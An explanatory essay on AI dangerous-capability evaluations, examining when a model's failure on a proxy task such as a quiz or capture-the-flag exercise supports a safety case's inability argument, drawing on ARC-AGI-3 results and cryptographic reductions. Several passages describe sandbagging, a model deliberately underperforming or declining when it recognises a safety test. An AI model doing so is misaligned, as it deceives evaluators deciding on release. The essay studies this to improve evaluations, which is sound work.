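# When failing an easier task shows that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

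## Why evaluators test stand-in tasks

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The harmful task itself, carried out under real conditions, is called the *threat task*. Evaluators can't run it as a test, because making the weapon would be a crime and might start an epidemic, and attacking a working grid would cause the damage they hope to prevent. Instead, they test a safe or affordable *proxy task*, such as answering written questions about virology or breaking into a practice network.

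When a model fails the proxy task, evaluators commonly infer that it would fail the threat task too. This inference is sound only in some cases, which matters because the developer has to decide whether to release the model.

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help. Developers cannot test for this by letting a model attack other people's critical systems. In August OpenAI reported that Astra had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that after more tests the company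 judged that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released the model two days later with the strengthened protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). It had said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of Critical, which is the kind of judgement a poor score on a stand-in task has to support.

A mistake is more serious when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy the model and nobody can recall it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a new risk-management framework that sets conditions for publishing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

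### The inability argument

A developer can defend a release decision in a document called a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Industries such as energy and transport developed the practice after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. The developer also has to say what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, the chance of the system causing an event that kills a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million per year. A score on a set of test questions doesn't establish such a claim by itself, so the developer also needs an argument that connects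 the score to the claim.

The simplest connection is an *inability argument*: the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. We might believe the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, because he is honest, or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond is safe however badly it is guarded.

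Their standard version of the argument begins with a *red team*, a group of people who play the attacker. The red team lists the strategies by which users, or the AI system acting by itself, could bring about an unacceptable outcome. Five claims then carry the argument:

1. If the system cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out the strategies on the red team's list.
2. The system cannot do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
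3. Fine-tuning of this kind reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
4. The system will remain unable to do the proxy tasks for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
5. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it is trying to anticipate.

If all five hold, the system cannot cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even one in which the developer has published the weights.

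Clymer and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of outcomes, strategies and proxies. In one row, the outcome is that terrorists use the AI system to develop a bioweapon. The strategy is that a terrorist asks a chatbot for a detailed bioweapon cookbook. The proxy is a score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.

The rest of this discussion focuses on claim 1. The other four claims are also hard to establish. A model might pick up missing steps after release, for example by training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, which would undermine claim 4. Red teams will inevitably overlook some strategies, and they are unlikely to find the best *scaffolding*, the software that others will add to the model to make it more capable, so for claim 5, evaluators can only show that the red team's search was good enough. But even if the chatbot cannot reach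 50% on the questions, will not learn to, and has been tested by a red team that missed nothing, it would still be dangerous if it could write a working cookbook anyway, and only claim 1 excludes that.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) require that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. They think evaluators might justify this for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, because such systems may approach the task in ways no human would. Evaluators often state the requirement more loosely by calling the proxy "easier", but that word needs an exact definition before anyone can rely on it.

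However it is worded, the claim applies only when a model fails the stand-in task. If a chatbot cannot answer basic questions about bioweapons, it presumably cannot write instructions for making them. But a chatbot that answers every question may still be no more useful to terrorists than the textbooks they have long had, so passing does not show that it has the dangerous capability.

Success on an array of proxy tasks would show that a system has a dangerous capability if the array covered every hard part of the threat task, including fitting the parts together. Clymer and colleagues write at one point that developers can show such a capability simply by demonstrating that the system performs an array of proxy tasks. But success on the question set in their own table would not be enough, even if developers added more question sets of the same difficulty.

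### Failing a test and lacking an ability

This asymmetry is easily confused with another, which concerns the proxy task alone and points the opposite way. Passing a test shows that a model can do what the test demands, but failing may only mean that the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance. *Elicitation* is the work of getting that performance, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts, and claims 2 and 3 are both about it.

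Poor elicitation can make a model seem far less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in how programs handle memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have been a serious mistake even if buffer overflows were a sensible proxy.

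Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a system can do. For misuse by people, this is stricter than the argument requires, because only the abilities that some attacker could bring out matter. They partly grant this. The concern is more serious for a system that might deliberately do badly on the test, which evaluators call sandbagging, and use its full abilities later.

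Success is stronger evidence than failure about whether a model can do the proxy task, but failure on the proxy is stronger evidence than success about whether it can do the threat task. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators must first show that its failure means it cannot do the proxy, which requires good elicitation. They must then show that a model that cannot do the proxy cannot do the threat task either, which requires claim 1. Better elicitation doesn't help with this second step, because even a year of fine-tuning on a badly chosen proxy could show only that the model is bad at the proxy.

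### From risk model to result in cyber security

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument in detail for cyber attacks. It sets out the chain of claims that a developer would have to fill in, from a risk model to a proxy task, then to an evaluation and a result. The system it describes is hypothetical, and the paper reports no scores.

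A risk model names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example from Goemans and colleagues, an AI system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This attacker might be a data analyst or an engineer who has technical skills but knows little about security, with at most $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The danger is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Goemans and colleagues count uplift when it raises the attacker to a higher tier. The next tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

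They choose two sets of capture-the-flag exercises as proxies, one on discovering vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. In each exercise, the player has to break into a practice system, or find the weakness in a program, to recover a hidden string of characters called the flag. A computer can mark the exercise because the player either finds the flag or does not.

Evaluators can let the model attempt the exercises alone, give it some human guidance, or run an uplift experiment in which people attempt them with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues want automated evaluations as well as experiments with people, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent on top of the model and get more from it than by chatting with it. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest efforts may be enough for an amateur, but for a state, evaluators should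 try the best prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning they know of until further rounds bring little improvement. Even then, the state may have private collections of vulnerabilities to train on that the evaluators cannot match.

The chain ends in a test result, for example that the system did not score higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on the vulnerability discovery exercises. The developer then works back through the chain, arguing that because the model cannot do the exercises at that level, it cannot raise the technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and so this risk model is no cause for concern.

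The second "so" is claim 1 again, labelled C4.x in the template. Goemans and colleagues say the exercises and pass mark are adequate if the system's failure to score above the mark implies that the risk model is of no concern. Developers would have to support this with expert opinion, or with experiments on how people of different skill do at the same exercises. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly at. That temptation bears directly on claim 1, since the surest way to get a failing score is to pick a proxy harder than the threat.

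Goemans and colleagues introduce proxies in the template as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but C4.x requires more than correlation. Performance on the proxy and performance in real attacks can rise and fall together across most models while one unusual model does badly on the proxy and well in real attacks. An inability argument must rule out such a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring harmful uplift, has a similar gap. It acknowledges that proxy tasks do not always predict what people and AI systems do in real decisions, and it proposes a numerical index of how similar two tasks are. Before researchers extend a finding to less similar tasks, the proxy should predict performance on tasks within a set range of similarity, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation.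 That standard is reasonable for prediction, but meeting it does not establish that a model which fails the proxy will fail the threat task.

Goemans and colleagues apply the same reasoning to choosing which attacks to examine. Developers cannot examine every possible attack, so they should examine at least the easiest risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot enable even those, it is unlikely to enable anything worse. The template therefore relies on two rankings of difficulty, one among attacks and one between an attack and the tasks that stand in for it.

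On the web page introducing its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute says that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute considers this a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It becomes less confident as scores approach the threshold, because it is less certain that the tests represent the real danger and that the threshold is in the right place. Developers then need additional arguments, such as ones about safeguards, though the institute expects these to still rely on some claims of inability.

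Google DeepMind has made an inability case that rests partly on proxy tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by an outside team, raises concerns about the case's scope and its use for decisions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its argument about models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely such aims are and whether safeguards would contain the harm.

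## What "easier" must mean for a failure to count

Evaluators who call a proxy task "easier" than the threat task can mean three things. The proxy may be less difficult for some reference group, for instance because people finish it sooner. Its scores may correlate with performance on the threat task. Or the proxy may be *necessary*, meaning that every system able to do the threat task can also do the proxy. Failing the proxy shows that a model cannot do the threat task only if the proxy is necessary.

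A task that is easier for people can be harder for a machine. A six-year-old can follow a bedtime story, while hardly any adult can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, yet a pocket calculator can do the multiplication and cannot follow the story. Someone who ranked these tasks by how hard people find them would wrongly conclude from the calculator's failure on the story that it cannot multiply.

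Correlation misleads less obviously. Suppose five of ten systems can do a threat task, and evaluators are choosing between two proxies for it.

| | Systems that can do both tasks | Proxy only | Threat task only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Proxy B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Results on Proxy A closely match results on the threat task, since nine of the ten systems can do both or neither. But one of the six systems that fail Proxy A can do the threat task. Only one system fails Proxy B, and it cannot do the threat task. Evaluators who chose by correlation would pick A, even though it can clear a dangerous system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes requiring an R² above 0.25, which would also lead evaluators to accept A (0.67) and reject B (0.11).

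### The definition in terms of sets

The proxy is necessary for the threat task if every system that can do the threat task can also do the proxy. In that case, failing the proxy is enough to show that a system cannot do the threat task.

The proxy is *strictly easier* than the threat task when T ⊆ P and P also contains at least one system not in T. Proxy B is strictly easier, because four systems can do it but not the threat task. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of the dangerous capability. Five in ten systems could do the threat task before the test, and five in nine of those that pass can do it. If P and T were the same set, passing would show that a system has the dangerous capability as firmly as failing shows that it doesn't. But a proxy that demanding would often be about as dangerous or expensive to run as the threat task itself.

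An evaluator must also specify which systems "every system" covers. Presumably everyone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head can follow a bedtime story, so the subset relation holds among people. It no longer holds if calculators are included, because they can do the multiplication but can't follow the story. Similarly, if every human expert in some dangerous field has a certain basic skill, that is evidence only about human experts. To apply it to a language model, the evaluator needs a reason to think that the relation holds for language models too, including the new one under test.

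### When people find a task easy and a model does not

Human difficulty only loosely predicts which tasks a model will fail. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle of the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a few given letters. The rank correlation between human difficulty and a model's miss rate was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Among four Qwen models of the same design, the correlation was about 0.3 at every size, so the larger models did not match human difficulty more closely.

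Tasks that are easier for people are sometimes harder for a model. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Most models did better on puzzles with more correct human judgments. But Aya Expanse 8B, a small model, solved 12.1% of the puzzles with one correct judgment and only 6.9% of those with two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong.

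On longer tasks, too, how hard a task is for people only loosely predicts how hard it is for a model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates tasks by how long a human expert takes to complete them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

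The sharpest recent counterexample to ranking by human ease is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games that people can finish in a session of about 20 minutes, and often in a few minutes. The foundation reports that humans can solve all of them. The best model at the March 2026 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. (That figure comes from the paper's April revision. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had put frontier AI at 0.26%.)

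In the same month, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, on tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. An evaluator who judged difficulty by how long tasks take humans would have rated a 20-minute game far easier than a 12-hour programming job. The evaluator would then have concluded from the model's failure at the games that it couldn't do the programming job.

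"Humans can solve all of them" means that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that ten out of ten people solved and another, bp35, that only two out of fourteen solved. Presumably some of the twelve who failed bp35 can do skilled work, so people don't need to be able to solve every game to do such work.

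The model's 0.50% also reflects how efficiently it played, not just how many games it solved. The score for a level is the square of the player's efficiency, so a player who needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so even the slowest completed level earns (1/5)², or 4%. With an average of 0.50%, Opus 4.6 could therefore have finished at most about one game in eight.

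METR's figure is uncertain too. It falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. METR (2026) also noted in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had relied on estimates for the rest. But 7 hours is about twenty times the length of a game session, so the counterexample still holds.

The test set-up hid Opus 4.6's ability to play one of the games, tr87. The model scored 0.0% under the official conditions and 97.1% with a *harness* (ARC Prize's term for the scaffolding around a model) that outside researchers had built for games of this type. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% even with the harness.

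The foundation set out to find such cases. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". We therefore cannot use ARC-AGI-3 to estimate how often evaluators go wrong when they judge a task's difficulty for AI by how easy humans find it. But one system that fails the easier task and does the harder one is enough to refute a claim about every system.

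The gap did not last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Ranking tasks by how easy humans find them is still unreliable, though. For months, models that could do long expert tasks failed games that ordinary people could finish, and a safety argument based on human ease would have been wrong throughout.

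### Two questions for a rule-out test

A *rule-out test* is one where evaluators take a model's failure to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. Whether a given result does show this depends on whether the test is clearly easier than the threat task and whether the model clearly fails it.

"Easier" in the first question has to mean that any model able to make a weapon could also pass the test. A test that biologists find simple may still require something that making a weapon does not, such as knowledge of an unrelated organism, and a model could fail it for that reason alone.

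To answer the second question, evaluators need to know both the model's score and what a system able to do the threat task would score. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and experts who can do the threat task score 60% on average. A model that scores 27% clearly fails. A model that scores 55% is below the experts' average, but a few badly written questions could account for the difference, and some of the experts probably scored 55% too.

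A few wrong answers do not amount to a failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) argues that a single failed item should not count as a missing capability, because the model may have produced an unlucky answer, the question may be ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the reply. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and it cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Models that can do the threat task would therefore fail a rule-out test that required a perfect score.

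A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the threat task requires the skill being tested and the model clearly fails. Writing a bioweapon manual surely requires writing a grammatical paragraph, but every current language model can do that, so testing for it rules nothing out. Evaluators can make the test harder until models fail again, but each added difficulty gives a reason to doubt that the threat task requires passing it. For a sufficiently capable model, there may be no test that meets both requirements.

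### Failing either of two test suites

Evaluators often use several proxies together, so they must decide how many the model has to fail. The cyber security template from Goemans and colleagues has a discovery suite and an exploitation suite, and scoring below the threshold on *either* one has to be enough to dismiss the risk model.

This is a strong condition. Let D be the set of systems that score above the mark in discovery, and E the set that do so in exploitation. If absence from either set puts a system outside T, then T ⊆ D and T ⊆ E, so every dangerous system must score above the mark in both suites. If the developer instead required the model to fail *both* suites, it would need only the weaker assumption that every dangerous system scores above the mark in at least one of them.

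Whether the strong condition is true depends on what the attack involves, which Goemans and colleagues describe in two ways. They first define the risk as uplift in "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", then explain it as letting a non-expert perform at an apprentice's level in "discovering or exploiting" vulnerabilities.

The condition fails with "or". A model might be poor at finding new flaws but very good at writing exploits. A data analyst with a grudge could look up a published flaw that a water company has not yet repaired and have the model write the exploit. This model would fail the discovery suite, so the template would let the developer dismiss the risk.

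With "and", the condition is more plausible because the risk model covers only attacks in which the AI system has to supply both skills. But the risk model no longer covers the analyst with the published flaw. The developer could add separate risk models for attacks that need help only with discovery and attacks that need help only with exploitation. To dismiss all of them, the developer would have to show that the AI system fails both suites.

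The pass mark creates another difficulty because a suite's score combines results from many exercises. Suppose a suite has 40 exercises and apprentices usually solve 20. A model that solves 15 falls below the mark. But if those 15 include every exercise on industrial control equipment, the model may be better than the apprentices at what an attack on a power grid requires. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that combined scores may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability. The inability argument requires T ⊆ P, where P means "scores above the mark", and this can be false even when every skill in the suite is relevant.

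### What the claim has to specify

"Can do" is still undefined, and T ⊆ P is neither true nor false until evaluators define it for both tasks. They have to specify who or what is doing the task, with which tools and how much money, in how many attempts, and how reliably.

Evaluators first have to decide whether the threat is a model working alone or a model helping a person. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an engineer can do the first but not the second. A model that can do only the second step will fail any proxy based on the first, but the engineer and the model can carry out the attack together. If the threat is a person with a model, evaluators should test people with models or choose a proxy for a step the person could not do.

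The person's resources also matter. Goemans and colleagues describe a state that might spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation, at the other extreme from the amateur with $1,000. They also define a "realistic setting" for the AI system, which includes its prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding, computing budget and internet access. A model may be able to break into a power company in the state's setting but not in the amateur's.

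Even settings that look like technical details can change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI reports that the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the game record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the history summarised instead of cut, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

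OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize now publishes results with both kinds of harness. It uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to show what each model can do with the features its developer built for it. An inability argument should use whichever harness gives the better score, because an attacker would too.

Evaluators often report a model's average success rate, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though 2% looks like inability on a chart of average scores.

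But a 2% average can also come from a harmless model. On a suite of 50 exercises, a consistent model might solve the same one every time and never solve any other, while an erratic model might have a 2% chance on every exercise at every attempt. Both average 2%. If an attacker picks one exercise and makes 100 attempts, the erratic model will probably succeed, but the consistent model will succeed only if the attacker picked the one it can solve. GPT-5 falls between these two cases, because it always solved some tasks, never solved others and sometimes solved the rest. Evaluators therefore need to report success rates for each exercise, over repeated attempts.

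The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the threat. Someone looking for any one badly defended company can try thousands and will know at once when an exploit works, while someone growing a virus may spend weeks on each attempt and not know why it failed. Some attacks must instead work reliably, for example when one mistake in a long operation would alert the defenders. The required reliability makes a large difference for current models. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability, but METR's analysis implies a horizon of only about an hour at 80%.

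A mismatch between the two tasks is safe only if it makes the proxy easier, for example by giving the model better tools, more attempts or a lower standard of reliability than the attacker would have. A failure then still counts. If the proxy is stricter, a dangerous model may fail it. For the amateur attacker in the template, a complete version of claim 1 might read: "If a model would enable a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to break into at least one power or water company, then with the same tools and at least as many attempts at each exercise, it would solve more of the suite than an apprentice does." This may well be false, but it is specific enough for someone to look for a counterexample.

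## Reductions in computing as the strictest model of "easier"

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that one task is at least as hard as another for every possible solver, including solvers that nobody has built yet. They do this with a *reduction*, which turns any solver of one problem into a solver of another using a stated amount of extra computation. A reduction would be ideal support for claim 1 because it would apply to the new model that evaluators have to judge, even though they can only survey older models.

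Two puzzles about networks show how this works. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have all met one another, Cal has met Dee, Dee has met Eve, and no other pair has met. The *clique* problem is to decide whether there is a group of a given size in which everyone has met everyone else. The *independent set* problem is to decide whether there is a group of a given size in which no two people have met. A programmer wants to find a clique of three, but her only program solves the independent set problem.

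She draws the opposite network, which links two people only if they have *not* met. It links Ana and Ben to both Dee and Eve, and it links Cal to Eve. She asks the program for three people with no links between them, and it returns Ana, Ben and Cal. People with no link in this network have met, so these three are the clique she wanted. This works for every network, because a group is a clique in one network exactly when it is an independent set in the opposite one (Lyuu, 2019, lecture notes). Anyone who can solve the independent set problem can therefore solve the clique problem by redrawing the network, so the independent set problem is at least as hard.

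Lyuu credits the result to Karp (1972), whose *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* connected many classic problems in this way. Either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Karp explains in *P Versus NP* that most researchers believe the problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. A reduction only ranks two problems by difficulty, so the evidence that either is hard has to come from elsewhere. Evaluators are better off here, because they need to know only that one particular model fails the proxy, which they can observe.

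### Which way the conversion runs

If every solver of B can be converted into a solver of A, then B is at least as hard as A, and if A has no solver, neither does B. For an evaluator, A is the proxy and B is the threat task, so the conversion must turn a system that can do the threat task into one that can do the proxy.

Computer scientists would say that the proxy *reduces to* the threat task. This sounds backwards because "reduce" suggests going from large to small. A University of Washington lecture warns students that the word seems to point the opposite way from its "≤" sign. Slides from Oakland University list reducing in the wrong direction as a common mistake.

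Evaluators can make the same mistake. Suppose an evaluator argues that anybody could turn a model that solves hacking exercises into a tool for attacking power companies, just by adding some software. That argument describes how to turn a proxy solver into a threat solver. If it is right, a pass is alarming, but a model that fails the exercises might still be able to attack a power company in some other way, so a fail doesn't show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

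### An attacker turned into a problem solver

Designers of codes face a similar difficulty to evaluators. They want to know that no attacker can break their system, but they can only test the attacks they think of. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* describes the usual remedy. The designer proves that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve. If the experts are right, no one can break the system.

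*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) discusses such a proof for a simple digital signature scheme. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The scheme uses a function f that everyone can run forwards but only the key holder can run backwards. To sign a message, the key holder puts it through a public scrambling function (a hash function) to get a number h. The signature is the number s for which f(s) = h.

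Now suppose that someone has a program that forges signatures. A cryptographer who has no key can use it to run f backwards. She has a number y and wants the s for which f(s) = y, so she runs the forger and answers its requests herself:

1. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, she picks a random number r and answers f(r). If the forger later asks for a signature on that message, she can give it r.
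2. For one message, which she picks at random, she answers y instead.
3. If the forger produces a signature for that message, it is a number s for which f(s) = y, and she has run f backwards.

Forging corresponds to the threat task here, and running f backwards corresponds to the proxy. The conversion uses only the forger's output, so she doesn't need to know how the forger works. The conversion would succeed even if the forger used a method that no cryptographer has thought of. To cover models that approach a task in ways no human would, evaluators would also need a conversion that doesn't depend on the model's method.

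### What a loose conversion proves

The cryptographer succeeds only if she guessed which message the forger would sign. If the forger requests 1,000 hashes, her guess is right about 0.1% of the time, so she can run f backwards only that often, even if the forger always works. Koblitz and Menezes call a reduction *tight* when its loss is small, where the loss is how many times longer the converted solver takes, multiplied by how many times less often it succeeds.

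Damgård compares the time an attacker takes to break a system with the time the resulting solver takes on the hard problem. Suppose the hard problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps. With a tight reduction, the solver takes about as many steps as the attacker, so breaking the system also takes at least about 2⁸⁰ steps, or 38 million years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. If an attacker that takes T steps gives a solver that takes T² steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which the same computer finishes in 18 minutes.

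For an AI model, the relevant cost is in success rates. Suppose a model does the threat task with success rate p, and the conversion then yields a proxy solver with a success rate of at least p/L − d. L is the factor by which the conversion divides the success rate, and d is a fixed amount that it may lose on top, for instance because the marking software misreads some answers. If tests show that the proxy rate is at most q, then p/L − d ≤ q, and therefore

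p ≤ L(q + d).

Suppose the model fails all 100 runs of the proxy. A model with a true success rate of 3% would do that about 5% of the time, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that q is at most about 3%. If L is 2 and d is 5%, then p is at most 2 × (3% + 5%) = 16%. If L is 20, the bound is 160%, which doesn't constrain p because no success rate can exceed 100%.

| Runs, all failed | q | L = 2, d = 5% | L = 20, d = 5% | L = 20, d = 0.1% |
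|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 16% | no limit | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% | no limit | 8% |

More testing can make up for a large L only if d is small. With L at 20 and d at 5%, even a million failed runs would leave the bound at 100%.

The 16% does not prove inability either, because an attacker may get many attempts. How much the result should change an evaluator's mind also depends on what they believed before the test.

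### Writing the conversion for an AI model

To find L and d for the bound, evaluators must specify how they would get a system that can do the threat task to do the proxy. This is easiest when the proxy is a recorded stage of the full task, as in staged attack simulations. Suppose an attacker in a practice network must steal an administrator's password before reaching the machine that controls the pumps, and software logs the theft. Evaluators can then give the model the whole task and check the log for the theft. Every run that reaches the machine includes the theft, so L is 1 and d covers only logging errors. If the log shows no theft in 100 runs, and logging errors are negligible, the model's success rate at the whole practice attack is at most about 3%.

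But this conversion starts from the practice attack, while the threat task is an attack on a real company. The evaluators need a second conversion, from real networks to the practice one, and they can't write it if some real company lets people reach its pumps without a password.

No conversion exists when the only link between the tasks is a feeling that they need similar skills. Take the bioweapon cookbook from Clymer and colleagues, with a set of questions as its proxy. Suppose one question is about a gene in a virus that the cookbook never mentions. An evaluator with a model that writes working cookbooks can't get the answer from a cookbook. They can only ask the model the question and hope it answers correctly, and they have no basis for choosing L or d.

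They could instead write questions whose answers every working cookbook must contain. The conversion would then consist of asking the model for the cookbook and looking up the answers in it. Nobody should run that procedure with a model that might produce a working cookbook, but being able to write the procedure down shows that the questions test something the threat task requires.

#### Whether a model that can do the whole will do the part

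Even with questions like these, a model might write the cookbook and still answer badly when asked directly. In cyber security, for example, suppose the threat task is to write a working exploit for a buffer overflow, and the proxy is to name the faulty line of code. A model could be good at writing exploits and bad at explaining them. But the evaluator can run the exploit under a memory checker, which reports the line at which the software first writes outside its allotted memory. Together, the model and the checker can usually name the faulty line.

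That conversion protects evaluators only if they use it in the test. If they just ask for the line number, a model that writes excellent exploits may fail. They should let the model answer with an exploit and have the checker work out the line number from it.

The signature proof also depends on the forger receiving inputs that look like those in a real attack. Otherwise, the forger could succeed often in real attacks but rarely in the conversion. Similarly, a model that recognises a short quiz about software flaws as a safety test may decline to answer or do badly on purpose, even though it would help with the same step in the middle of a long job. A logged stage partly avoids this problem, because the model works on the whole job and nobody asks it to do the stage separately.

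#### Average and worst cases

A reduction such as the one from cliques to independent sets assumes a solver that works on every input. AI models succeed on only some inputs, and a conversion may produce mostly inputs they fail on. Suppose a program is good at finding independent sets in sparse networks, where each of 100 people has met five others, but bad at finding them in crowded ones. To find cliques in a sparse network, the programmer would run the program on the opposite network, which is crowded because each person is linked to the 94 people they haven't met. If the program failed there, that would not show that it is bad at finding independent sets in sparse networks.

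An average depends on which inputs someone chooses. Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls trying in the 1970s to explain why simple methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. He analysed their performance on randomly generated examples. The mathematics worked, but the approach had limited influence because he could not show that the random examples resembled the ones people meet in practice. Evaluators have the same problem when they report an average over exercises they wrote themselves.

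Some reductions do connect the average case of one problem to the worst case of another. Designers of lattice-based cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on them. But these reductions can add enormously to the running time. Koblitz and Menezes cite a calculation for one of them, with reasonable settings, in which the converted solver takes 2⁵⁰⁴ times as long as the original, a factor with 152 digits.

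#### What the conversion is allowed to use

Complexity theorists usually ignore the extra work a conversion takes, as long as it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, but evaluators have to account for it. If the conversion needs a biologist to interpret the model's output, it shows only that a model with the dangerous capability could do the proxy with the biologist's help, so failing the proxy without that help doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. If the conversion runs the model 50 times and combines the results, the test has to allow 50 runs.

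A conversion can also rely on something that exists but nobody can find. Koblitz and Menezes found this flaw in a 2006 analysis by Mihir Bellare of NMAC, a method for tagging messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. Bellare's proof converted an attacker on NMAC into an attacker on one of its components, using a pair of messages with a special property. Such a pair exists, but finding one is infeasible. He estimated how hard the component was to break by considering only attacks that someone could carry out. Koblitz and Menezes argue that he also had to consider attacks that start with similarly unfindable information. When they included those attacks, the guarantee for one version of NMAC fell from about 2⁴⁴ queries (18 trillion) to at most 2²² (4 million).

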